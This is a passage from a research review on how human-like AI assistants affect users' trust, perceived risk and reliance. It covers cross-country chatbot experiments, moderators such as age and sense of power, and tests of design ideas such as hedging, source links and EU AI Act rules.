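Profession is an imperfect measure of expertise too. The security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study rated how often they made forecasts at work at only 3.7 out of 7, so some of them may have had little practice at forecasting. A stronger study would record people's profession, test their knowledge and ask them to rate it themselves before they interact with the assistant, so that it could distinguish overconfident amateurs from cautious professionals.

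## Differences by country, sense of power and attitude to AI

Characteristics other than expertise might also weaken or reverse the effect of a human-like assistant. Researchers have compared people from different countries, people who feel powerful or powerless, sceptics, socially anxious students and older adults. Most of these comparisons are about trust, and they usually show a weaker effect in one group rather than an opposite one. Only the comparison by sense of power shows a clear reversal of perceived risk. This comparison also suggests that experts should find a human-like adviser *less* risky, which conflicts with the pattern Reani and colleagues found.

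### Chats with the same model in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 3,500 people from ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. In the first, 1,100 participants talked to the model for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. About 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Heavy users of AI found the chatbot about as human-like as light users did, which is weak evidence against the idea that people gradually stop seeing such systems as human-like.

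The researchers also asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. People mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

The second study used these answers to design more and less human-like versions of the chatbot. It had 400 participants in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers randomly and independently varied two sets of cues:

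- **Design characteristics.** The human-like version had a human emoji and a local name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji, a neutral tone and consistently quick replies.
- **Conversational sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version was factual and kept to the task.

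Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the version with both human-like design and sociability cues scored 0.386 points higher than the version with neither. Design cues alone added 0.204 points and sociability cues alone added 0.181, so their combined effect was about the sum of the two.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that number and decided how many to return. Someone who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. She ends up with 110 if it returns 50, but only 60 if it returns nothing.

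Participants entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations (*d*). Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is too small to matter, ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. With about 600 people per version, the data are compatible with an effect of at most about 0.11 standard deviations in either direction.

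This is stronger evidence than the null result on trust in the David experiment. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues increased human-likeness by about a third of a standard deviation. If the correlation of 0.39 between perceived anthropomorphism and cognitive trust in the David experiment were entirely causal, that increase should have raised trust by about 0.13 standard deviations, which is slightly too large to be consistent with their data. But the game they used is an imperfect test of cognitive trust. They told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so sending it money required trust in its generosity rather than its accuracy.

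The human-like cues made people more engaged, and they sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the least (*d* = 0.25), perhaps partly because the chatbot also wrote more. A company would have been wrong to treat these longer conversations as a sign of trust.

Participants did not find the more human-like versions more competent or intelligent, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest is why trust did not rise. This explanation fits the David data, in which only cognitive trust was associated with lower perceived risk.

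### Brazil, Japan and the problem of subgroups

Some countries differed from the average result. When the chatbot was more human-like, Brazilian participants said they trusted it more, were keener to use it again and saw it more as a friend. Japanese participants reported the opposite on all three measures for the version with a human-like design but a factual manner. The researchers suggest that people who are familiar with human-like machines may notice inauthenticity more, and they mention the uncanny valley. The informal tone may also have struck some Japanese users as rude.

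The apparent reversal of self-reported trust between two countries may be due to chance. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect only fairly large effects (*d* = 0.40). The researchers also compared three human-like versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those 108 comparisons would be significant by chance if the cues had no effect anywhere.

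Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these subgroup analyses exploratory and say the aim is "not to draw definitive country-level conclusions". In their abstract, they make a stronger claim, that design choices that foster trust in one country may reduce it in another. The more cautious reading fits the evidence better. A new experiment in Brazil and Japan alone, with several hundred people per version, could settle whether the difference is real.

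A later study in different countries found no such contrast. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) asked 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria to rate chatbots in simulated conversations. Some of the chatbots behaved like companions, for example by validating the user's feelings or calling her "my darling". Companion-like behaviour slightly lowered cognitive and affective trust, and reactions to it did not differ significantly between the four countries. Indian and Nigerian participants did, however, trust chatbots in general more than Americans did. Higher trust in a country therefore doesn't imply that human-like cues have a larger effect there.

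Anthis and colleagues also found that companion-like behaviour lowered cognitive trust slightly less among people who rated their own AI expertise highly. If experts penalised warmth, one would expect the opposite, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants were also reading other people's conversations, and "my darling" may seem more absurd to an onlooker than to the person in the chat.

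### From talk about food to risky advice

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues deliberately chose harmless topics, and they say the results may not hold when people want medical or financial guidance. One reason is that a poor recipe ruins a meal at most. Users would probably see little risk in following either version's suggestions about food, so a friendly manner could hardly make them seem safer.

People can also judge for themselves what a chatbot says about food, so they have less need to rely on its manner than a novice getting financial advice does. Human-like cues could therefore matter more for financial or medical advice than they did here.

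Human-like cues could matter less for serious advice if people examine it more carefully, or could backfire if emojis seem out of place in a conversation about a pension. The trust game involved money, but the chatbot gave no advice about it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human-like cues do not automatically create trust, but weak evidence about how risky serious advice seems.

### Sceptics, socially anxious students and older adults

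Three smaller studies compared groups within one country. Mackay, Zuo and Kebe (2026), in *Anthropomorphic AI and Consumer Skepticism*, surveyed 277 bank customers in Sierra Leone about AI banking services. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* reports a survey of 501 students in southwest China. Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, ran an experiment with 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83.

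None of these studies measured perceived risk. The first two rows of the table show how strongly perceived anthropomorphism was associated with each outcome, and the last two show the effect of adding a photograph. The rows use different scales, so only the two groups within a row can be compared.

| Groups compared | Outcome | First group | Second group | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less and more sceptical customers | Trust | 0.284 | 0.118 | Attenuation |
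| Less and more socially anxious students | Perceived intelligence | 1.85 | 1.45 | Attenuation |
| Younger and older adults | Trust (1 to 7) | +0.94 | −0.08 | No clear effect in older adults |
| Younger and older adults | Reliance (1 to 4) | +0.31 | +0.25 | Similar in both groups |

Mackay and colleagues found that the link between human-likeness and trust was weaker among sceptical customers but still positive. Their figures therefore do not show that human-like design can backfire among these customers, as they suggest.

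Customers with higher scepticism scores trusted the AI more (a correlation of 0.66) and were more willing to adopt it, although scepticism should go with distrust. The scores may be reversed, with high numbers meaning less scepticism. If so, the link between human-likeness and trust would be weaker among the least sceptical customers, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

The student survey has a different design, with perceived anthropomorphism as the moderator. Among students who saw chatbots as not very human-like, those with more social anxiety thought chatbots were more intelligent. This link disappeared among students who saw chatbots as more human-like. An interaction can be read in either direction, so this also means that perceived human-likeness was less closely linked to perceived intelligence among more anxious students. The table's figures for this survey are calculated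 from the published coefficients and compare students one standard deviation below and above average anxiety.

This weakening affects an impression that may lead to trust, rather than trust itself. Students who thought chatbots were intelligent also tended to trust them (a correlation of 0.80), and human-likeness did not detectably change that link. A correlation this high suggests that the two questionnaires partly measure the same general opinion of AI.

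Pak and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence because they assigned the design at random. Participants imagined having diabetes and answered 30 questions about managing it, with advice from a smartphone app that was wrong on 10 of them. The app showed either gears or a photograph of a smiling young doctor. The photograph raised younger adults' trust from 4.46 to 5.40, but older adults' trust barely changed (5.20 with the gears and 5.12 with the doctor).

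The photograph's effect on trust differed significantly between the age groups. The slight drop among older adults could easily be due to chance, so the effect weakened or vanished with age but did not reverse. Older adults already trusted the gears version more than younger adults did, which left less room for an increase. Pak and colleagues also suggest that older people may have responded less to a doctor in her twenties.

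The photograph made both age groups more likely to accept the app's advice without looking at the alternatives, although it did not noticeably change how much the older participants said they trusted the app. Accuracy was about the same with either picture (62% to 66% correct), so the extra reliance did no apparent harm overall. However, the published averages do not separate good advice from bad. A doctor's photograph also suggests medical authority as well as a human presence.

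The researchers recruited people without diabetes so that differences in medical knowledge would not affect the results. The experiment therefore tests the effect of age rather than expertise, and it needs repeating because each group had only about 15 people.

In Anthis and colleagues' first study, with 628 Americans, older participants again reacted differently from younger ones. Companion-like behaviour lowered cognitive trust among the older half and among women, but had no significant effect on the younger half or on men. In direct comparisons, its effect on how likeable or human-like the chatbot seemed differed significantly between these groups, but the researchers report no significant difference for trust. At most, the effect on trust was weaker among younger people and men.

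### A slot machine with a face

The clearest reversal of perceived risk comes from *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?* (Kim and McGill, 2011). The researchers asked 61 students to write about a time when they had power over someone else, or when someone else had power over them. The students then saw a picture of a slot machine in what they thought was an unrelated study. Three red bars on the machine resembled two eyes and a mouth in one version and formed a single strip in the other.

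In a second experiment, 84 students did the same writing task and then read about skin cancer. One text described skin cancers as members of a crime family who attack people, and the other used ordinary medical language. The table shows the average perceived risk, on a scale of 1 to 7 for the slot machine and 1 to 9 for skin cancer.

| Students' sense of power | Plain slot machine | Slot machine with a face | Plain description of cancer | Cancer as a criminal |
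|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 5.02 | 4.53 | 7.00 | 6.08 |
| Powerless | 4.81 | 5.41 | 6.59 | 7.45 |

The human-like version seemed less risky to students who felt powerful and riskier to those who felt powerless. The difference between the groups was significant in both experiments. The researchers assigned both the writing task and the design at random, so a hidden trait such as optimism is unlikely to explain it.

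The drop in perceived risk among powerful students just missed significance in each experiment (*p* of about 0.09 and 0.08). Two such drops in the same direction are fairly unlikely to be chance (combined *p* of about 0.02). But each group had only about 15 to 21 students, so the true effects may be much smaller than those in the table.

Kim and McGill attribute the reversal to a sense of control. When a thing seems human, people expect it to treat them as other people do. People who usually get their way feel able to handle it, while others feel at its mercy. In the cancer experiment, powerful students felt more able to fight off the human-like disease than the plain one, while powerless students felt less able. The evidence that control explains the difference in perceived risk is only suggestive (*p* = 0.06), because the researchers measured control rather than assigning it.

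They also found that experience can change how human a thing seems. In a third experiment, 79 students played a slot machine programmed to let them win or lose. Students who felt powerful thought the machine looked more human after winning than after losing (6.55 against 4.62 out of 9). Investors might similarly come to see David as more human because his earlier advice made them money.

### What a sense of control predicts for experts

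If knowing about finance makes investors feel in control, Kim and McGill's reasoning implies that David should seem less risky than bot#156 to experts and more risky to novices. Reani and colleagues instead estimated that human-likeness went with slightly more perceived risk among people who rated their own knowledge highly.

Both results may be right, because the human-like thing has a different role in each. A slot machine takes the player's money, so a player who thinks she can influence the machine has a reason, even if mistaken, to feel safer. David only recommends a fund, so an investor who thinks she can influence him has no more influence over the fund's price. She may even find his advice less reassuring if she thinks she could talk him into recommending anything. Kim and McGill leave open what happens when the human-like thing protects people from a risk, as a vaccine does, and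 an adviser is more like a vaccine than a slot machine.

The assumption that expertise brings a sense of control is also doubtful. A fund manager may know especially well that nobody controls the market, and she may feel powerless at work. Kim and McGill varied power over other people, which is different from knowledge. They asked students how much they knew about skin cancer, but only to check that this did not explain the results. They do not report whether knowledgeable students reacted differently to the human-like description.

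The quality of the evidence also differs. Kim and McGill's experiments were small but randomised, while the association in the David experiment could come from confidence or from a habit of choosing high numbers. A theory that reconciles the two sets of results would be premature until someone shows that David's manner raises perceived risk among experts.

A single experiment could test both ideas. Researchers would first test investors' financial knowledge, then randomly assign them to recall a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it. They would also randomly vary whether the adviser is called David or bot#156, and whether they describe the market in human terms, such as moody and vengeful. They would then ask separately how much control investors feel they have over the adviser, how much they feel they have over the outcome, and how risky it seems to follow the advice.

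If a sense of control matters only for the source of danger, feeling powerful should make the moody market less frightening but not change reactions to David. If it also matters for advisers, David should seem safer to people who recalled having power. If experts simply distrust charm, people with high test scores should see more risk in David whichever memory they wrote about.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Kim and McGill's. If risk ratings varied as much as they did in the David experiment, it would need about 1,270 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between powerful and powerless investors in how much David's manner changed their ratings.

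## Tests of ways to keep users' trust in line with accuracy

Companies have to choose their assistants' manner before researchers have settled how different users react to it. Reani and colleagues therefore end their paper with three design proposals for AI advisers in finance and other high-stakes fields.

| Proposal | Result behind it |
|---|---|
| Give a short reason for each recommendation, with its data and its uncertainty | People who thought the adviser competent saw less risk |
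| Use friendly language only alongside that evidence | People who felt that the adviser cared about them did not see less risk |
| Ask users how much they know. Give knowledgeable users more evidence, less warmth and more prominent uncertainty, and give novices guided explanations | Among people who rated their own knowledge highly, human-likeness went with a smaller gain in trust, and possibly with more perceived risk |

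The researchers tested none of these designs. Every adviser in their experiment gave reasons for its recommendation, and the advisers differed only in photo, name and manner of speaking. The results in the right-hand column are correlations between participants' answers, so an adviser that displays its data may not earn the kind of trust that went with lower perceived risk.

The proposals also lack a clear aim. Reani and colleagues write that signs of competence may lower perceived risk, "if this is a sought-after effect", but they also want users to stop accepting wrong advice without scrutiny. These aims conflict when the advice is bad. Suppose a bank's adviser recommends a sound fund with a 10% chance of a serious loss and a reckless one with a 40% chance, and customers put both at 25%. A design that lowers both estimates to 15% reduces perceived risk but leaves customers badly wrong about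 the reckless fund. A design that moves the estimates to 15% and 35% leaves average perceived risk unchanged but is much more useful.

Most of the experiments below separately recorded how often people accepted right and wrong answers, which shows whether a design helps people tell good advice from bad. None of them measured perceived risk.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether an assistant should admit uncertainty. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. Everyone could look things up elsewhere. In one version, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the phrases were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

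| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with "I'm not sure" | AI with "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Participants correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

When the AI hedged in the first person, people were less likely to accept its wrong answers, with no apparent loss when it was right. Overall accuracy rose significantly, from 63.9% to 72.8%, but the separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis.

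People still did much better without the AI on the questions it got wrong, so whether it helps depends on how often it is right. Based on the figures in the table, the version without hedges would help users only if it were right at least 75% of the time. With "I'm not sure", the threshold would be about 58%. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people more careful in general. When an answer was wrong but had no hedge, participants who saw first-person hedges on other answers were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for participants who never saw one. Hedging mainly the answers that are likely to be wrong could work better still.

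The evidence is weak for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the first-person wording works better. Only "I'm not sure" lowered agreement significantly compared with no hedges, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other. Within each group, agreement fell more for hedged answers with the impersonal wording (14 percentage points) than with "I" (6 points). The clearest difference was that people were less keen to use the version that said "I'm not sure".

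The experiment also measured how human the assistant seemed, using the same questionnaire as the David experiment. The score was 3.00 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.07 without any. So an assistant can make people more careful without seeming less human.

This result fits poorly with the first proposal. Reani and colleagues list disclosing uncertainty among the signs of competence that may lower perceived risk. In this experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5, so they would more plausibly raise perceived risk. That would be a good outcome if the advice is doubtful.

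Small changes in wording may greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "sure" is too large to be.

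### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The other parts of the competence-first proposal are to give a reason for each recommendation and to say where it comes from. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with answers from a fictitious model that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

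The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages. They show how many questions people would get right with a model of the stated accuracy if they accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong | Correct answers if the model is right 50% of the time | Correct answers if it is right 90% of the time |
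|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with the model whether it was right or wrong, much as they did for laypeople judging moles. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a designer should want. (People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

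Showing sources alone works best when the model is often wrong, but sources with an explanation work better once it is right more than about 57% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, users shown sources with an explanation would reject about 18 right answers and accept about 8 wrong ones in every 100 questions. As assistants become more accurate, a design that only makes people more suspicious can do more harm than good.

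The benefit of sources depends on their quality and on whether people read them. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links.

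An adviser that displays impressive sources could satisfy the competence-first proposal and still mislead people. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites evidence that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or invented, and that this trust usually falls once users check the references and find them inaccurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) likewise notes that citations can increase trust even when they do little to support the answer.

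Contradictions can also help users reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation. The contradictions arose by accident, so the questions they appeared on may have been easier. But when Chen and colleagues later added contradictions deliberately, agreement fell from 85% to 62%.

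Chen and colleagues put contradictions in half of the right answers too, so a contradiction did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, no explanation for a right answer contradicted itself. If that is typical, Kim and colleagues' suggestion that software should find and highlight contradictions is promising. It would draw attention to a fault in the advice itself, which a change of name or photo cannot do.

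### A novice who claims to be an expert

The third proposal depends on users describing their own knowledge accurately. An amateur trader who rates himself 6 out of 7 after one lucky year would get the adviser's version for knowledgeable users. That version might have figures for the fund's volatility, a link to its prospectus and a prominent statement of uncertainty, but little small talk.

He would lose the guided explanation, which might have told him in plain words how the fund could lose money. He may not understand the figures, and he probably won't open the prospectus. He may even take the formal presentation as a sign that the adviser is competent, and so feel safer than he should.

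But the version for experts would also protect him. Displaying uncertainty prominently should make him more careful, and Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that he would accept fewer wrong answers from a neutral adviser than from a warm one. He may need that protection because people in their experiment who felt familiar with a topic agreed more with wrong answers about it.

A novice who honestly rates herself 2 is arguably worse off. She gets guided explanations in a warmer tone, both of which seem to make people accept more advice, good or bad, and novices are the least able to spot bad advice. Under the first proposal she would still see a short note on uncertainty, but Reani and colleagues reserve the extra safeguards for users who say they know a lot.

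Mistaken self-ratings could be common. Suppose 20 of a bank's 100 customers know a lot about investing, and 15 of those 20 rate themselves highly. If a quarter of the other 80 also rate themselves highly, the version for experts would go to 35 customers, and 20 of them would be novices.

A short knowledge test would reduce these errors, though some customers would dislike taking one. A simpler solution is to show everyone the uncertainty and let users choose how much detail they want. Personalisation would be worth the trouble only if it worked better than that design, and the differences by self-rated knowledge in the David experiment were small.

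Knowledge of chatbots may be a better guide than knowledge of the topic to how well users' trust matches a chatbot's accuracy. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who reported more familiarity with AI and chatbot terms were correct more often when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.012), with no detectable loss when it was right. This is another self-rating, and participants gave it after the task, so the result justifies testing such a measure but not adopting it.

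### Making the assistant less human-like

Another approach is to make the assistant's output less human-like. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dehumanizing Machines* that researchers have done little work on how to do this. One tool is DumT, a method for controlling how human-like a model's tone is. Slides from a Stanford lecture describe the method and list overreliance among the possible harms of a human-like tone.

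Yazan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this approach. Applied in reverse, its results suggest that a plainer manner would make people more cautious about both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. Chen and colleagues' machine video had a more selective effect, on answers that contradicted themselves, but their analysis did not test whether the video changed reliance on right answers differently from reliance on wrong ones.

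Yazan and colleagues' study also partly tests the proposal to allow warmth only alongside evidence. The researchers told the chatbot to link to its sources, and both its warm and neutral answers contained working links. Warmth still seemed to increase agreement with wrong answers. Participants hardly used the links, which made up about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. The full proposal remains untested because the chatbot gave no estimate of its own uncertainty, but placing evidence next to friendly language does not appear to be enough.

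Removing warmth also has drawbacks. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites research in which human-like agents improved adherence in online healthcare consultations, strengthened the bond with patients in psychiatry and made legal tools accessible to non-experts. Kara, writing for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, argues that familiar or emotionally attuned agents engage people more, which can be useful in education, eldercare and therapy. Even Akbulut and colleagues, who detail the risks of human-like AI, describe its effects as often benign.

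The most important benefit of a warm assistant would be that people ask for help they would otherwise go without. A patient may find it easier to describe an embarrassing symptom to a kind assistant than to a cold one. Suppose 100 people have such a symptom. If 40 of them ask a plain assistant that is right 90% of the time, 36 get good advice and 4 get bad advice. If 60 ask a warm assistant, but training for warmth has raised its error rate by about 7 percentage points, about 50 get good advice and 10 get bad advice.

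The warm assistant helps 14 more people and misleads 6 more. It is probably better if those 20 people would otherwise have ignored the symptom, but probably worse if they would have seen a doctor. The numbers of people who ask are invented, and engagement is a poor substitute for measuring them, because people can send a friendly chatbot more messages without seeking more help.

Hedging has a similar problem, because the version of the assistant that said "I'm not sure" improved people's answers but made them less willing to use it. If a company adopted it, customers might switch to a more confident competitor and end up worse informed. Warmth might offset that loss if a friendly assistant can admit doubt without putting people off.

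### What rules require

*I'm Not Sure, But…* describes Article 14 of the draft EU AI Act as requiring developers to create and evaluate ways to prevent overreliance. The final article is narrower. It covers only high-risk systems, which include credit scoring but not investment advice, and it requires developers to enable the people overseeing such a system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

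Making users aware of the risk may not change their trust much. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment, for instance, did not reduce trust. Hedges inside the answer reduced it more, perhaps because people had to read them to reach the answer.

Article 50 of the Act requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That prevents one kind of deception but does not address how a friendly manner affects people who already know, as Yazan and colleagues' participants did. Neither article restricts names, photos or small talk.

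A stricter rule might forbid assistants from using the word "I". It would rule out "I'm not sure", though an impersonal hedge might work about as well. A rule could instead require assistants to express uncertainty, but Kim and colleagues advise regulators against such blanket requirements until there is more research. A company could comply by hedging every answer, and the hedges wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

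Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that policymakers themselves use human-like terms for AI, sometimes in legislation, and that calling an output the system's "judgement" can dilute accountability. It also suggests that people who see AI systems as intentional agents may give their outputs too much weight, but the experiments with product descriptions and the companion video offer little support for this. The point about accountability does not depend on that claim. A bank is responsible if its adviser recommends an unsuitable fund, whether or not the customer thought of David as a person.
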